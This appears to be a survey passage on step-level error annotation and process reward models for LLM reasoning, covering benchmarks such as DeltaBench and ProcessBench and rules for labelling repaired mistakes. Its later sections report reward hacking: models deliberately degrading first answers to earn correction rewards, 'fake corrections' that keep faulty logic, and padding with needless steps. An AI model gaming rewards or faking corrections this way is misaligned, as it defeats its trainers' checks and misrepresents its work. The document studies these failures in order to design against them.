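*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* labels premises and conclusions separately but does not link them. It uses 175 multiple-choice questions on American civil procedure. Every step before the conclusion is a premise, and a faulty premise can be labeled as a misinterpretation, irrelevant or a factual hallucination. The conclusion's label records both whether the chosen option is correct and whether the premises contain errors, as in "right conclusion from false premises".

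One question concerns Marla, who is on a two-year course in Denver and has no definite plans to leave. One of the model's premises is that her intentions are ambiguous, although under the legal test open-ended plans are enough to make Colorado her home. The model still chooses the right option, so it reaches a right conclusion from a false premise. Such cases are common. GPT-4o chose the right option for 73.7% of the questions, but only 44.5% of its answers were both right and free of faulty premises.

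Unlike PARC's labels, which record whether an inference is valid, these labels record whether its conclusion is true. A "wrong conclusion from false premises" could follow validly from a misreading of the law, or it could contain a second error. Without links between conclusions and their premises, a false premise also counts against a conclusion that doesn't depend on it.

### Load-bearing premises in AudioProcessBench

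The annotators of *AudioProcessBench* identify propagated errors without drawing a graph. They check whether a later step uses the false claim as a "load-bearing premise", for instance to rule out an answer or support a conclusion. If one step falsely reports a dog bark and another uses the bark to choose an answer, they label both steps as existence errors (sounds wrongly reported as present or absent). They label a step correct if it only restates or organises earlier steps and doesn't strengthen the false conclusion.

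AudioProcessBench instructed the models that drafted its labels to apply a similar test to original mistakes. A false claim counts as an error only if a later step relies on it or it appears in the final answer. Under PARC's definitions, a false aside is a native error even if no later step uses it. A verifier given only the steps so far can't apply AudioProcessBench's test reliably, because whether a claim counts as an error can depend on later steps or the final answer.

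Restating an error is hard to distinguish from relying on it. In a published example, step 2 lists two speakers and misses a third. Step 3 reads, "We can identify two distinct speakers", and step 4 gives two as the answer. On a scale from −1 to 1, step 2 scores −0.8 and step 3 scores −0.7 for reinforcing the mistake. Another annotator could reasonably call step 3 a restatement and accept it.

Giving later steps the original error's type preserves the cause, but the labels don't show which steps inherited it. The benchmark's count of 3,132 steps with existence errors includes inherited ones, so the number of times a model misjudged whether a sound was there must be lower. PARC's labels mark the steps that inherited an error but not the type of error, which a user can find by following the premise links.

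### Where an error begins and where it becomes visible

Reasoning can go wrong before the first step that fails a check. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, distinguish an error's origin from the step where it becomes visible. In one of their medical examples, a solution has to explain the cell damage behind a boy's diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim, steps 3 and 4 add plausible facts about the immune system, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a diuretic. A verifier that checked the steps in order flagged step 5, although the error began at step 2.

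It is less clear that step 5 inherited its error. Beta cells don't produce furosemide, regardless of the causes given in step 2, so under PARC's definitions step 5 would have a native error. A single step number can identify where the first error occurred, but not the source of a later one.

Wang and colleagues' PRO method checks each step in two directions. The incoming check tests whether the question and earlier steps support the step, and the outgoing check tests whether the step is a valid basis for the next one. If a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, either that step or the next could be at fault. PRO then splits both steps into smaller pieces and checks again. If the conflict remains, a model proposes possible sources, and PRO rewrites up to five of them to see which repair removes the conflict.

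The table compares PRO with PARC, Graph of Verification and a prompt that judges the whole solution at once. The methods were tested on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and on 450 medical solutions, half of which had an inserted error. Scores are averages over four models.

| Method | GSM8K, errors located | GSM8K, correct solutions accepted | Medical, errors located | Medical, correct solutions accepted |
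|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 65.2 | 91.3 | 25.3 | 78.1 |
| PARC | 67.0 | 82.8 | 25.6 | 81.0 |
| Graph of Verification | 71.9 | 95.2 | 25.7 | 77.4 |
| PRO | 74.0 | 93.3 | 36.9 | 69.8 |

PARC does worse here than its results on PERL suggest. On GSM8K it located slightly more errors than the whole-solution prompt but rejected about twice as many correct solutions. The test does not measure how well a method distinguishes accumulation errors from native ones, which is PARC's main strength. PRO located the most errors on both sets but also rejected the most correct medical solutions.

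The choice among candidate origins matters most to PRO's performance. In a test with Qwen2.5-32B on ProcessBench, PRO located 68.1% of errors. It located only 44.9% without this choice, but 56.3% with the outgoing check and splitting also removed. Detecting a conflict between two steps is evidently not enough to identify which of them, or which earlier step, introduced the error.

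## Grading long reasoning in sections: DeltaBench

Most of the datasets described so far average between five and fifteen steps per solution, few enough for an annotator to check them all. A reasoning model's trace can have hundreds of steps. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had annotators grade larger units called sections instead. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, came out in February 2025 and contains 1,236 traces: 562 on mathematics, 373 on programming, 154 on physics, chemistry and biology, and 147 on general reasoning. The traces come from three reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

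### Why annotators need larger pieces

DeltaBench traces average 4,418 tokens. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that ProcessBench's solutions average 264 tokens for GSM8K problems and about 760 for olympiad problems. Newer traces can be much longer than DeltaBench's. The same team ran the open model Nemotron-3-Super on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, and its traces averaged 13,025 tokens and about 154 steps.

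Long traces are hard to grade for reasons besides the time they take to read. He et al. found that many steps in long traces were too small to grade sensibly or added little to the solution. Chen et al. surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and four had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when a trace branched or corrected itself.

### Two-stage segmentation

He et al. first split each trace at double line breaks and called the pieces steps. GPT-4 then grouped the steps into sections by naming the first and last step of each section, and wrote a short summary of each one. Each section should be an independent subtask, such as analysing the problem or checking a calculation. If a section had more than 50 steps, they divided it again. The traces have between 2 and 53 sections, with an average of 16, and the average section has about 280 tokens.

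GPT-4 only had to name boundaries, so it couldn't alter the text, as a model occasionally did when it re-cut ProcessBench's solutions. The line breaks are a weaker basis for segmentation. Wang and colleagues point out that a double line break can fall in the middle of a program or a derivation, and that some models rarely use them. The grouping stage can rejoin a divided program, but it can't split a piece that is too long. A language model may also segment the same trace differently each time, they warn, and that could change the labels.

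### Four tags for each section

Annotators gave every section four tags and recorded some details:

| Tag | Question | Details recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy shift | Does the section introduce a new method? | the step that introduces it |
| Usefulness | Can the section help to reach the right answer? | none |
| Correctness | Does the section contain an error? | the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction |
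| Reflection | Does the model reflect on its work, and is the reflection correct? | the step where the reflection begins |

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The answer is 47. An annotator might tag an invented trace like this:

| Section | Content | New strategy | Useful | Correct | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds 33 multiples of 3 and 20 of 5, subtracts 7 multiples of 15 and gets 46 | no | yes | no | none |
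| 2 | Lists the multiples of 15, finds only 6 and changes the answer to 47 | no | yes | yes | correct |
| 3 | Counts the numbers again in blocks of 15 and gets 47 | yes | debatable | yes | correct |

Section 1 is wrong but useful, because the solution needs its counts of 33 and 20. Section 3 is correct, but the model already had the answer. PRM800K's three ratings put correctness and progress on one scale, so they can't mark a step as both wrong and useful.

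Within a section, this is still first-error annotation, but an error in section 1 doesn't end the labelling, so the annotator also grades sections 2 and 3. He et al. consider this an advantage over benchmarks that ask only for the first error in a solution.

The written explanations take extra work, but an experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that such information is useful. They had Nemotron-3-Super retry 877 solutions in which other models had flagged errors. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps were wrong, and 76.2% when also given a description of each error and its severity. Models wrote those descriptions, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of human ones.

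Annotation cost about $15 per trace, or roughly $18,500 for the whole set. Each trace had three annotators and two reviewers, and five specialists made spot checks. He et al. gave some traces to more than one annotation team to check consistency, but they published no agreement rate, so the labels' reliability is hard to compare with that of DeepMind's or AgentProcessBench's labels.

### What the tags showed

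On average, 27% of the sections in a trace failed the usefulness test. He et al. call these sections redundant, but a section that tries an unsuccessful approach also fails the test, even if it repeats nothing. QwQ-32B-Preview had the lowest share of useful sections, at 70%. These figures may overstate the waste in ordinary output, because the team used automatic checks to select traces that were likely to contain errors.

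About 67.8% of reflections were useless. Here, a reflection is effective only if it leads to the right answer, a stricter standard than the tag, which records whether the reflection itself is correct. For example, a model could correctly fix a sign error and still get the wrong answer because of a later mistake. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest proportion of effective reflections, and all the models reflected more effectively in mathematics than in other subjects.

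Later studies also found that reflection rarely corrects a wrong answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) studied eight models and found that over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, while the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined the checks that DeepSeek-R1 makes after giving an answer. These checks fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting. Both results concern reflection after a first answer, so they exclude corrections made while working towards it, which DeltaBench includes. A check that confirms a right answer may still be useful, because the answer could have been wrong.

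He and colleagues also used the annotations to sort errors into 23 types. Calculation errors made up 17.9% of QwQ-32B-Preview's errors but only 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's. The most common error in DeepSeek-R1's output was flawed reasoning.

### Scoring critics and PRMs

A verifier has to find all the wrong sections in a trace. Suppose sections 4 and 9 are wrong and the verifier flags 4, 5 and 6. Its precision is 1/3, because one of its three flags is right, and its recall is 1/2, because it found one of the two errors. The F1 for this trace is 0.4. DeltaBench's macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all traces, so a trace with one wrong section counts as much as a trace with ten.

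For PRMs, He and colleagues didn't reuse score thresholds from step-level datasets such as ProcessBench, because a PRM's scores may be distributed differently on long traces. They set the threshold at

t = μ − σ

where μ is the mean of the PRM's scores across DeltaBench and σ is their standard deviation. If the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.25, the PRM flags every section that scores below 0.55.

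The threshold affects the results considerably. Under this rule, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was the best PRM, with an F1 of 29.2. With the threshold at the lowest 5% of all scores, its F1 rose to 46.5, higher than any critic's. He et al. think this second rule overestimates PRMs because it forces them to flag a fixed proportion. Both thresholds depend on the scores for the whole benchmark, so someone with a single trace to grade couldn't calculate either.

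Ranking the sections of each trace by score avoids the problem. The section that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest was wrong in 49.2% of traces. This PRM would be somewhat useful for deciding which section to check first, even though its verdicts are poor.

Critics did worse as traces got longer, while PRMs were steadier but scored lower overall. You et al. also tested on DeltaBench and found that long traces seemed to confuse a model that judged the whole trace at once.

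*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) later applied the format to research agents. Verifiers have to find the spans that contain errors in records of the agents' work, and the benchmark reports both macro-F1 and accuracy on the first error.

### Results since 2025

GPT-4 Turbo had the best score in the original tests, at 40.8. Wang and colleagues used the same scoring method to test critics from 2026 on 1,226 of the traces. They also tried a "jury", in which three runs of the open model gpt-oss-120b judge a trace separately and then discuss their findings.

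| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, best single run | 40.0 | 46.9 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2025 result) | 37.4 | 57.2 | 40.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.8 | 54.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.9 | 65.6 | 47.2 |
| Jury, after discussion | 43.7 | 65.7 | 47.9 |
| Jury, all flags combined without discussion | 44.8 | 64.1 | 48.2 |

The three runs flagged different errors, so pooling them raised recall. The discussion did not improve F1. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement over 2025 to their prompt and their way of handling errors that spread to later steps. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

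A gain of about seven points in eighteen months is small, given how much models improved over that time. GPT-5.4 does far better on Hard2Verify, where its harmonic mean of errors caught and correct steps accepted was 83.9, compared with 61.8 on DeltaBench. Long, untidy traces may be harder to check than finished proofs, but two peculiarities in DeltaBench's scoring complicate the comparison.

Wang et al. report that DeltaBench's published scoring program counts useless sections as errors. He et al. had prompted the critics to look for errors, so a critic could lose marks for passing a section that is correct but unhelpful. The program also merges correctness and usefulness, which the annotators had labeled separately.

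Second, the program ignores flags after the last annotated section. When Wang and colleagues pooled the sections of all traces, GPT-5.4's F1 was 46.2 under DeltaBench's rules but 26.9 when every flag counted. The ignored flags presumably explain most of the difference.

### A mistake and its repair in one section

If GPT-4 had grouped the first two sections of the counting example together, the mistake and its repair would share one correctness tag, which would hide one or the other. An annotator could still record which step contains the first error and that a correct reflection begins a few steps later, which would suggest a repair. But the record wouldn't link the two, and the reflection might concern something else. The benchmark's score also doesn't use these details.

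It is similarly unclear how to tag a section whose error is repaired in a later one. He and colleagues give no rule for this in their description of the tags or in the appendices. Taken literally, the correctness tag should mark section 1 of the counting example as wrong, because the section contains an error. But Chen and colleagues say that DeltaBench leaves out errors that the model may have corrected later. If so, a critic that finds such an error is marked as raising a false alarm.

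Chen and colleagues tested their system on 13 traces from DeltaBench. They split the traces into 2,030 sentences, about 156 per trace, and had annotators label the 1,171 that made a checkable claim, including those with errors that the model later corrected. The mathematics student who tried their display noticed that several flagged steps in one trace were followed by expressions of doubt that referred back to them. The model had reached an impossible digit and gone back to change earlier ones, and some of these corrections worked.

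A prompt written for sections may not work on sentences. On the same traces, GPT-5 found 66% of the errors with a prompt designed for individual steps, but only 4% with a lightly adapted version of DeltaBench's prompt. Chen and colleagues don't explain the gap, which could come from the prompts' wording as well as the size of the unit each was written for.

Annotators can avoid part of the problem by keeping small units inside the large ones. In *ReasoningLens*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a model to group small pieces of a trace into spans with a common purpose, such as validation or backtracking, and then label the operations within each span. A reader can get an overview from the spans and still see a mistake and its repair as separate pieces.

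ReasoningLens also distinguishes overthinking from logical errors, much as DeltaBench separates usefulness from correctness. On 130 test traces, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached an F1 of 87.0 for overthinking and 60.3 for logical errors. ReasonEval found the opposite on PRM800K, where redundancy was harder to detect than errors. GPT-5.4 inserted the faults in the ReasoningLens test, which may have made the overthinking unusually easy to spot.

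## Labelling mistakes that the model later corrects

Unlike He and colleagues, Yang and colleagues published a rule for labelling mistakes that the model later corrects. They wrote it in *Beyond the First Error* because they wanted to train a PRM on long chains of thought. Labels that stop at the first error don't cover the steps where the model recovers, which may be why the three open PRMs they tested did worse on solutions with corrected mistakes.

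### Error propagation and error cessation

After an error, a step can build on the mistake or put the reasoning back on track. Yang and colleagues have a rule for each case:

- **Error propagation:** if earlier steps are wrong and the current step builds on them, without correcting them or introducing a new approach, the current step is also wrong.
- **Error cessation:** if earlier steps are wrong but the current step corrects them, or introduces a new approach that is free of errors, the current step is correct.

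A mistaken step is still wrong even if the model corrects it later. Labels estimated by sampling continuations can fail to show this, because a continuation may fix the mistake and reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find these successes so that they don't count in the step's favour.

One published example gives the distances and times of five runners and asks who had the second highest average speed. The correct answer is Briana, who ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, for a speed of 1.6. The model divides time by distance instead of distance by time.

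| Steps | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Restates the data and explains how to find an average speed | 1 |
| 5 | Gets Evelyn's speed right, but gives 0.625 for Briana | 0 |
| 6 | Calculates the other three speeds and puts Carla second | 0 |
| 7 | Compares the five speeds again and still puts Carla second | 0 |
| 8 | Rechecks the divisions, makes the same mistake and approves the result | 0 |
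| 9 | Notices the mistake, gets 1.6 and puts Briana second | 1 |
| 10–11 | Confirms the ranking and answers "Briana" | 1 |

A dataset that stops at the first error would omit the repair in step 9, and the all-later rule would label that step as incorrect. Step 8 opens with "Wait, let's recheck", but the check fails, so its label discourages a PRM from rewarding reflective language alone.

The two rules don't cover a true step that neither uses the mistake nor repairs it. Suppose step 6 had only calculated the other three speeds. They don't depend on Briana's, so the step wouldn't build on the error, but it wouldn't correct anything or start a new approach either. The language model that assigned the labels was prompted to give 0 to any step after an error that brings neither a correction nor a new idea, so this step would probably get 0, while the dependency rule would accept it. Until a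 step repairs the error, the prompt works much like the all-later rule.

The prompt has a separate rule for the last step, which gets 1 if its answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The last step can therefore be labelled correct even if its answer depends on an uncorrected error.

### Training on labels from after the error

Yang and colleagues tried three models as judges, and OpenAI's o1 did best. Human checkers approved a judgement only if both its score and its explanation were reasonable. They approved 96.3% of o1's judgements, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on about 1.7 million samples with model-written labels. The solutions in those samples came from a generator that had learned where to divide steps from traces re-segmented in much the same way as ProcessBench's.

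The step-level test used 800 solutions labelled by o1 and human annotators. Its precision and recall measure how well a PRM accepts correct steps, not how well it flags wrong ones.

| PRM | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' PRM | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 | 0.768 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.523 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.936 | 0.351 | 0.512 |

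The best baseline is not very strong. If about 61% of the steps were correct, a verifier that accepted every step would get an F1 of 0.76. MathShepherd and Skywork instead reject most correct steps, which fits their poor results on corrected solutions.

The test labels also follow Yang and colleagues' rules, which favours a PRM trained on those rules. A PRM trained to reject everything after an error would be marked wrong at step 9 even if it recognised every mathematical error. Scoring only the steps up to the first error, where the conventions mostly give the same labels, would show how much of the lead comes from the rules.

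Final-answer accuracy offers a way to compare the PRMs that doesn't depend on the step labels. When each PRM chose among 64 solutions per problem, the new one got 81.6% right on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 77.8% for MathShepherd, the next best. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, both got 8 right. The new PRM's lead over the average baseline grew from 0.4 points on GSM8K, where solutions averaged 2.5 reflection words, to 8 points on AIME, where they averaged 12. This fits the idea that the new labels help with reflective traces, but the AIME solutions were also longer and the problems harder.

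A more direct test compared labels for every step with labels that stopped at the first error.

| Training labels | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 79.2% | 7 of 30 |
| Up to the first error, same solutions | 78.0% | 6 of 30 |
| Up to the first error, extra solutions to match the number of labels | 79.2% | 5 of 30 |

With equal numbers of labels, the two methods tied on MATH500 when the PRMs chose among 64 solutions, and the truncated labels did slightly better when they chose among 16 or 32. The full labels did better on AIME, but only by one or two problems. Labels from after the error therefore seem to help mainly by providing more training data per solution. It would be more informative to know whether the PRMs trained on truncated labels fail to recognise repairs, but Yang and colleagues give no step-level scores for them.

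### Scoring a solution by its last step

Yang and colleagues rank whole solutions by the PRM's score for the last step, as do Gan and colleagues. Suppose a PRM gives the runners solution 0.95 for steps 1 to 4, 0.1 for steps 5 to 8, 0.9 for step 9 and 0.95 for the last two. The minimum is 0.1 and the product is below 0.0001, so ranking by either would put this solution near the bottom. The last step scores 0.95, so ranking by that score does not penalize the solution for the mistake.

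How step scores are combined can therefore determine whether a corrected mistake counts, even if the labels stay the same. This also affects Yang and colleagues' test on corrected solutions, because they don't explain how they combined step scores to judge the whole solution. If they used the minimum score, a PRM that correctly flagged step 5 was bound to fail the test.

The last step often just states the answer, and in Yang and colleagues' data its label depends only on whether that answer is right. When their PRM ranks finished solutions by the last step's score, it therefore does nearly the same thing as an outcome reward model, so the 81.6% is weak evidence for the propagation and cessation rules. Search is a better test because it uses the scores of intermediate steps. When the PRMs chose the best of eight candidates at each step, the new PRM reached 75.0% on MATH500 and the best baseline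 reached 74.0%, a difference of five problems.

Last-step scoring may also make the choice of step boundaries less important. Yang and colleagues tested their PRM on AIME traces from a small DeepSeek model, with ten candidates per problem, at most two of them correct. The PRM selected a correct candidate for 16 of the 30 problems when they split the traces at reflection words, and for 15 when they split at double line breaks. The best baseline selected a correct candidate for 11 and 10 problems, respectively.

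### Errors that the model never recovers from

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ignores mistakes that the model later corrects, because the method looks only for the step that made an attempt fail. The model compares its own failed attempt with a reference solution, finds that step and writes a replacement.

Their prompt therefore asks for the first "critical error". This must be a factual error or logical fallacy that disrupts the current line of reasoning, and it "must not be recovered from". The prompted model has to check that no later step corrects or disputes it.

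In one failed attempt, the model has to find the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of whole numbers that never settles into a repeating pattern. Around substep 10, it assumes that a finite number of blocks would force the sequence to repeat. It relies on this assumption until substep 142 and concludes that the number must be infinite. The correct answer is 2,026.

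In a trace with a mistake at step 5, a repair at step 7 and a fatal mistake at step 12, ProcessBench's label would be step 5 and InT's would be step 12. Under the propagation and cessation rules, steps 5 and 6 are wrong, step 7 is correct, and the reasoning goes wrong again at step 12. How InT treats step 5 depends on step 7, so, like AudioProcessBench's test for errors, it suits finished attempts better than it suits a PRM that scores steps as they appear.

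Yang, Bai and colleagues tested the replacements on 334 problems that a small Qwen model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They let the model continue 32 times from different points:

- after the original wrong step, it solved 29 problems
- from just before that step, it solved 31
- after the replacement step, it solved 80

The replacements help, but much of the benefit comes from the reference solution. Without it, the model solved only 47 problems. The experiment doesn't compare critical errors with first errors of any kind, so it can't show whether ignoring repaired mistakes made a difference.

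### Doubt without repair

InT's second test excludes an error that a later step merely disputes, but a model can express doubt without fixing the mistake. *FoE* (2026) examined what happens when researchers insert a message pointing out an error into the trace. In the first solution within a trace, Qwen3-8B truly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. Another 32.4% of responses were fake corrections, in which the model changed the text but continued the faulty logic. In later solutions within the same trace, 64.2% of responses were fake corrections and 31.1% were refusals to correct, leaving about 5% that were real corrections.

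A labeller who treats every "wait" as a repair would mark many bad steps as correct. The error cessation rule avoids this in principle, because the step has to fix the mistake, but the judge must be good enough to check whether it did.

*First Try Matters* found that corrections to a finished answer are also uncommon. In *REIN* (2026), reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong draft answers (11.0%) and changed 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%) to wrong ones.

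### Learning about repairs from final answers

Gan and colleagues' PRM estimates the chance that each step breaks or repairs the reasoning, so it also needs examples of repairs. PRM800K has few, so the team mixed its step-labelled solutions with three times as many solutions labelled only by outcome.

An outcome label can teach the PRM about repairs indirectly. Suppose the PRM gives a probability of at least 1 − ε that the reasoning is in a bad state after some step, and a probability of at least 1 − δ that it is in a good state at the end. Then the probability of recovering from that bad state must be at least

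1 − δ / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.94. So if the PRM assigns a high probability to an error in a trace, and training pushes it to accept the ending, it must also assign a high probability to a repair somewhere in between, but the label doesn't specify where. The PRM can also fit the label by scoring the suspicious step as correct, so it still needs some step labels.

To test whether modelling repairs matters, the team trained a version with every repair probability set to zero.

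| Task | With repair | Without repair |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a search | 72.2 | 68.9 |
| Rewards for reinforcement learning | 65.4 | 63.2 |
| ProcessBench | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Choosing among finished solutions | 74.4 | 73.6 |

This is better evidence for allowing repairs than Yang and colleagues' comparison, because both columns use the same training data. The benefit is largest in search, where a PRM that doesn't allow repairs keeps penalising a line of reasoning after the model has corrected the mistake.

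The fitted PRM also carries little forward from one state to the next. The formula for g_t, the probability of a good state, can be rewritten as

g_t = β_t + (1 − α_t − β_t) g_{t−1}

The median value of 1 − α_t − β_t was 0.092, so in a typical step, changing the previous state from certainly bad to certainly good would raise the new score by only about nine percentage points. Past mistakes can still affect the score, because the PRM estimates α_t and β_t from the whole trace so far.

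Other recent PRMs don't allow for repairs. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses strict prefix labels, and the PRM in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) is designed to keep the reward low for every step after the first error. Gan and colleagues trained a version of the second PRM on their own data, and it scored 61.8 in search. Their own PRM scored 68.9 even without repair, so repair can't explain most of the gap between their full design and this one.

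### Whether a repaired mistake should cost anything

One reason to penalize corrected mistakes is that they take extra time and computing power even when the final answer is right. Another is that a model that relies on catching its mistakes will sometimes miss one. But a penalty could discourage the model from flagging mistakes, because it may score higher by ignoring an error than by writing "that's wrong, let me redo it".

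*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that halving the reward for each extra attempt at a problem reduced the number of attempts by about 10% without lowering the success rate. The model could keep trying until it got the problem right. The penalty applied to whole attempts, though, and a penalty for each mistake within a trace might work differently.

Not penalizing mistakes that a model later corrects may encourage it to make more of them. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to defend or revise an answer after a challenge. They point out that a reward for the final answer alone is the same whether a model keeps a right answer or abandons it and later returns to it. In their experiments, models trained on accuracy alone abandoned right answers and returned to them increasingly often.

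### Mistakes made in order to repair them

If a repair earns a reward, a model might learn to make mistakes and then fix them. Whether this raises its total reward depends on how the step scores are combined. Suppose each correct step scores 1, each wrong step scores 0, and the total reward is the sum. A solution with six correct steps scores 6. If the model adds a mistake and then a repair, the solution scores 7, because the repair counts as a correct step.

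*ELLA* (2021) describes a well-known precedent from reinforcement learning, an agent that learned to ride a bicycle in circles around its goal because it kept collecting reward that way. To prevent this, *ELLA* caps the bonus for each subtask. Another remedy is to subtract as much reward for a setback as the recovery adds. The survey *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) describes a classic result on this, potential-based reward shaping. The extra reward for a step is the change in a score attached to the current state, and rewards of this form don't alter which behaviour is best.

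If each step were rewarded by the change in Gan and colleagues' g, with no discounting of later rewards, a mistake that lowers g from 0.95 to 0.10 would score −0.85, and a full repair would score +0.85. Over a whole solution, these rewards add up to the last value of g minus the first, so this has the same effect as scoring the solution by its last step.

Training methods for self-correction don't always balance the two. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewards two successive answers to a problem. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

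r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

With α = 10, two right answers receive a total reward of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one receives 11. If training credited the first answer with the whole total, the model would get more reward by deliberately answering wrong first and then correcting itself. But when Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B this way, the accuracy of its first answers rose from 53.3% to 55.3%. A penalty for drifting from the original model may have helped prevent deliberate mistakes.

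While developing their method, Abbasloo and Cheng saw models degrade their first answer so that there was something to correct, but they don't say how often this happened. It didn't show up in their final runs, where first answers became more accurate. Their reward formula probably helps, because a deliberate mistake can't earn more than the best score for a right first answer. The model earns 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4 if it gives a right first answer, keeps it and judges the challenge correctly. A wrong first answer can earn at most 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, and only if the challenger is also wrong.

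Several methods avoid the incentive by rewarding only the correction:

- *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) has a model reflect on a failed attempt and try again. If the second attempt succeeds, only the words of the reflection earn a reward.
- *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) starts from a trace that already contains a mistake and trains the model to prefer a correction to the next wrong step. The mistake is part of the input, so the training objective doesn't directly make it more likely.
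- *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) first trains correction separately from direct reasoning, partly to avoid reward hacking.

InT does less to separate the two. It trains the model to imitate both the replacement step and everything before the critical error. A repaired mistake isn't critical, so the imitated text can include both the mistake and its repair, and training would make both more likely.

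All the evidence of deliberate mistakes concerns whole answers. No published experiment seems to have rewarded repairs step by step and then measured whether the model made more mistakes. Gan and colleagues came close when they used their PRM's step scores as rewards, though only for problems where every attempt had failed. They gave each step only its own score, so a mistake got no credit for the repair that followed. The resulting model solved more problems, but they didn't report how often it made and repaired mistakes. The risk that a model would make mistakes in order to be rewarded for repairing them seems real, because ScalePRM's model also learned to exploit a step reward by adding needless steps.

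## Letting the model or its confidence set the step boundaries

Most of the datasets described so far take their step boundaries from line breaks. For some, a second model first moved the breaks (ProcessBench) or grouped the pieces into sections (DeltaBench). OpenAI trained its generator to write one step per line. Newer methods let the model that writes a solution mark its own steps, or derive the boundaries from the model's confidence in each word.

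### Line breaks and sentences

A line break can fall in the middle of a thought. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small model is simplifying an expression with complex numbers. The model writes "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" and then, after a double line break, the equation. A grader who treats each piece as a step has to label the first piece even though it is half a sentence and contains no claim.

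Reasoning models produce even smaller pieces. Xiong and colleagues found that most open reasoning models write more than 150 pieces per trace, each only about 30 tokens long. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's traces averaged 14 pieces of 37 tokens on grade-school problems and 469 pieces of 28 tokens on competition problems.

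Belkhiter and colleagues used double line breaks anyway, because models write them without prompting and many earlier projects rely on them. Their system classifies each step as it appears and stops the model once it has moved from building an answer to checking it. The system therefore needs step boundaries that are visible in the text right away.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* compares splitting reasoning traces into paragraphs and into sentences, using labels for 17 kinds of mental process, such as deduction, forming a hypothesis and checking one's own work. Across the full dataset, 82.2% of paragraphs contained exactly one kind of process and about 16% contained two. On 100 randomly chosen traces, splitting at sentences instead of paragraphs raised the share of pieces with a single kind from 73.2% to 89.0%. It also raised the number of pieces per trace from 111.7 to 182.3,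 so an annotator would have 63% more to label.

These labels describe kinds of thinking, not correctness. A paragraph with one valid and one invalid deduction contains a single kind of process, but no single correctness label fits it. The 82.2% therefore doesn't measure how often one label of "correct" or "incorrect" would fit a whole paragraph.

### StepWiser's chunks

Xiong and colleagues trained models to mark their own steps, which they call chunks, while writing. Three principles define a good chunk:

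- **Unified purpose:** everything in the chunk serves one objective, such as setting up an equation or finishing a calculation.
- **Logical cohesion:** the lines form an unbroken line of reasoning, and a new chunk begins when the focus shifts.
- **Clear transition:** a new chunk begins when the work enters a new phase, for example when the model stops solving for a variable and starts verifying the answer.

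The third principle should usually put a mistake and a later check that finds it in different chunks.

The researchers made the training examples as follows:

1. The base model writes 16 solutions to each of 20,000 mathematics problems.
2. The researchers discard the wrong solutions and keep up to four correct ones per problem.
3. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the principles and puts tags around the chunks of each solution. It makes eight attempts per solution.
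4. The researchers keep only the attempts that reproduce the original text exactly and use the tags properly.
5. They fine-tune the base model on the tagged solutions.

The fourth step guards against changes to the text, which can occur when a model is prompted to split it and did occur in a few ProcessBench solutions. StepWiser's examples are limited because they all have correct answers, so they don't show the model how to divide a failed attempt.

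After fine-tuning, the models wrote fewer and longer steps and solved about as many MATH500 problems.

| Model | Boundaries | Steps per solution | Tokens per solution | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | double line breaks | 9.6 | 687 | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | own chunks | 6.0 | 714 | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | double line breaks | 9.9 | 733 | 73.3% |
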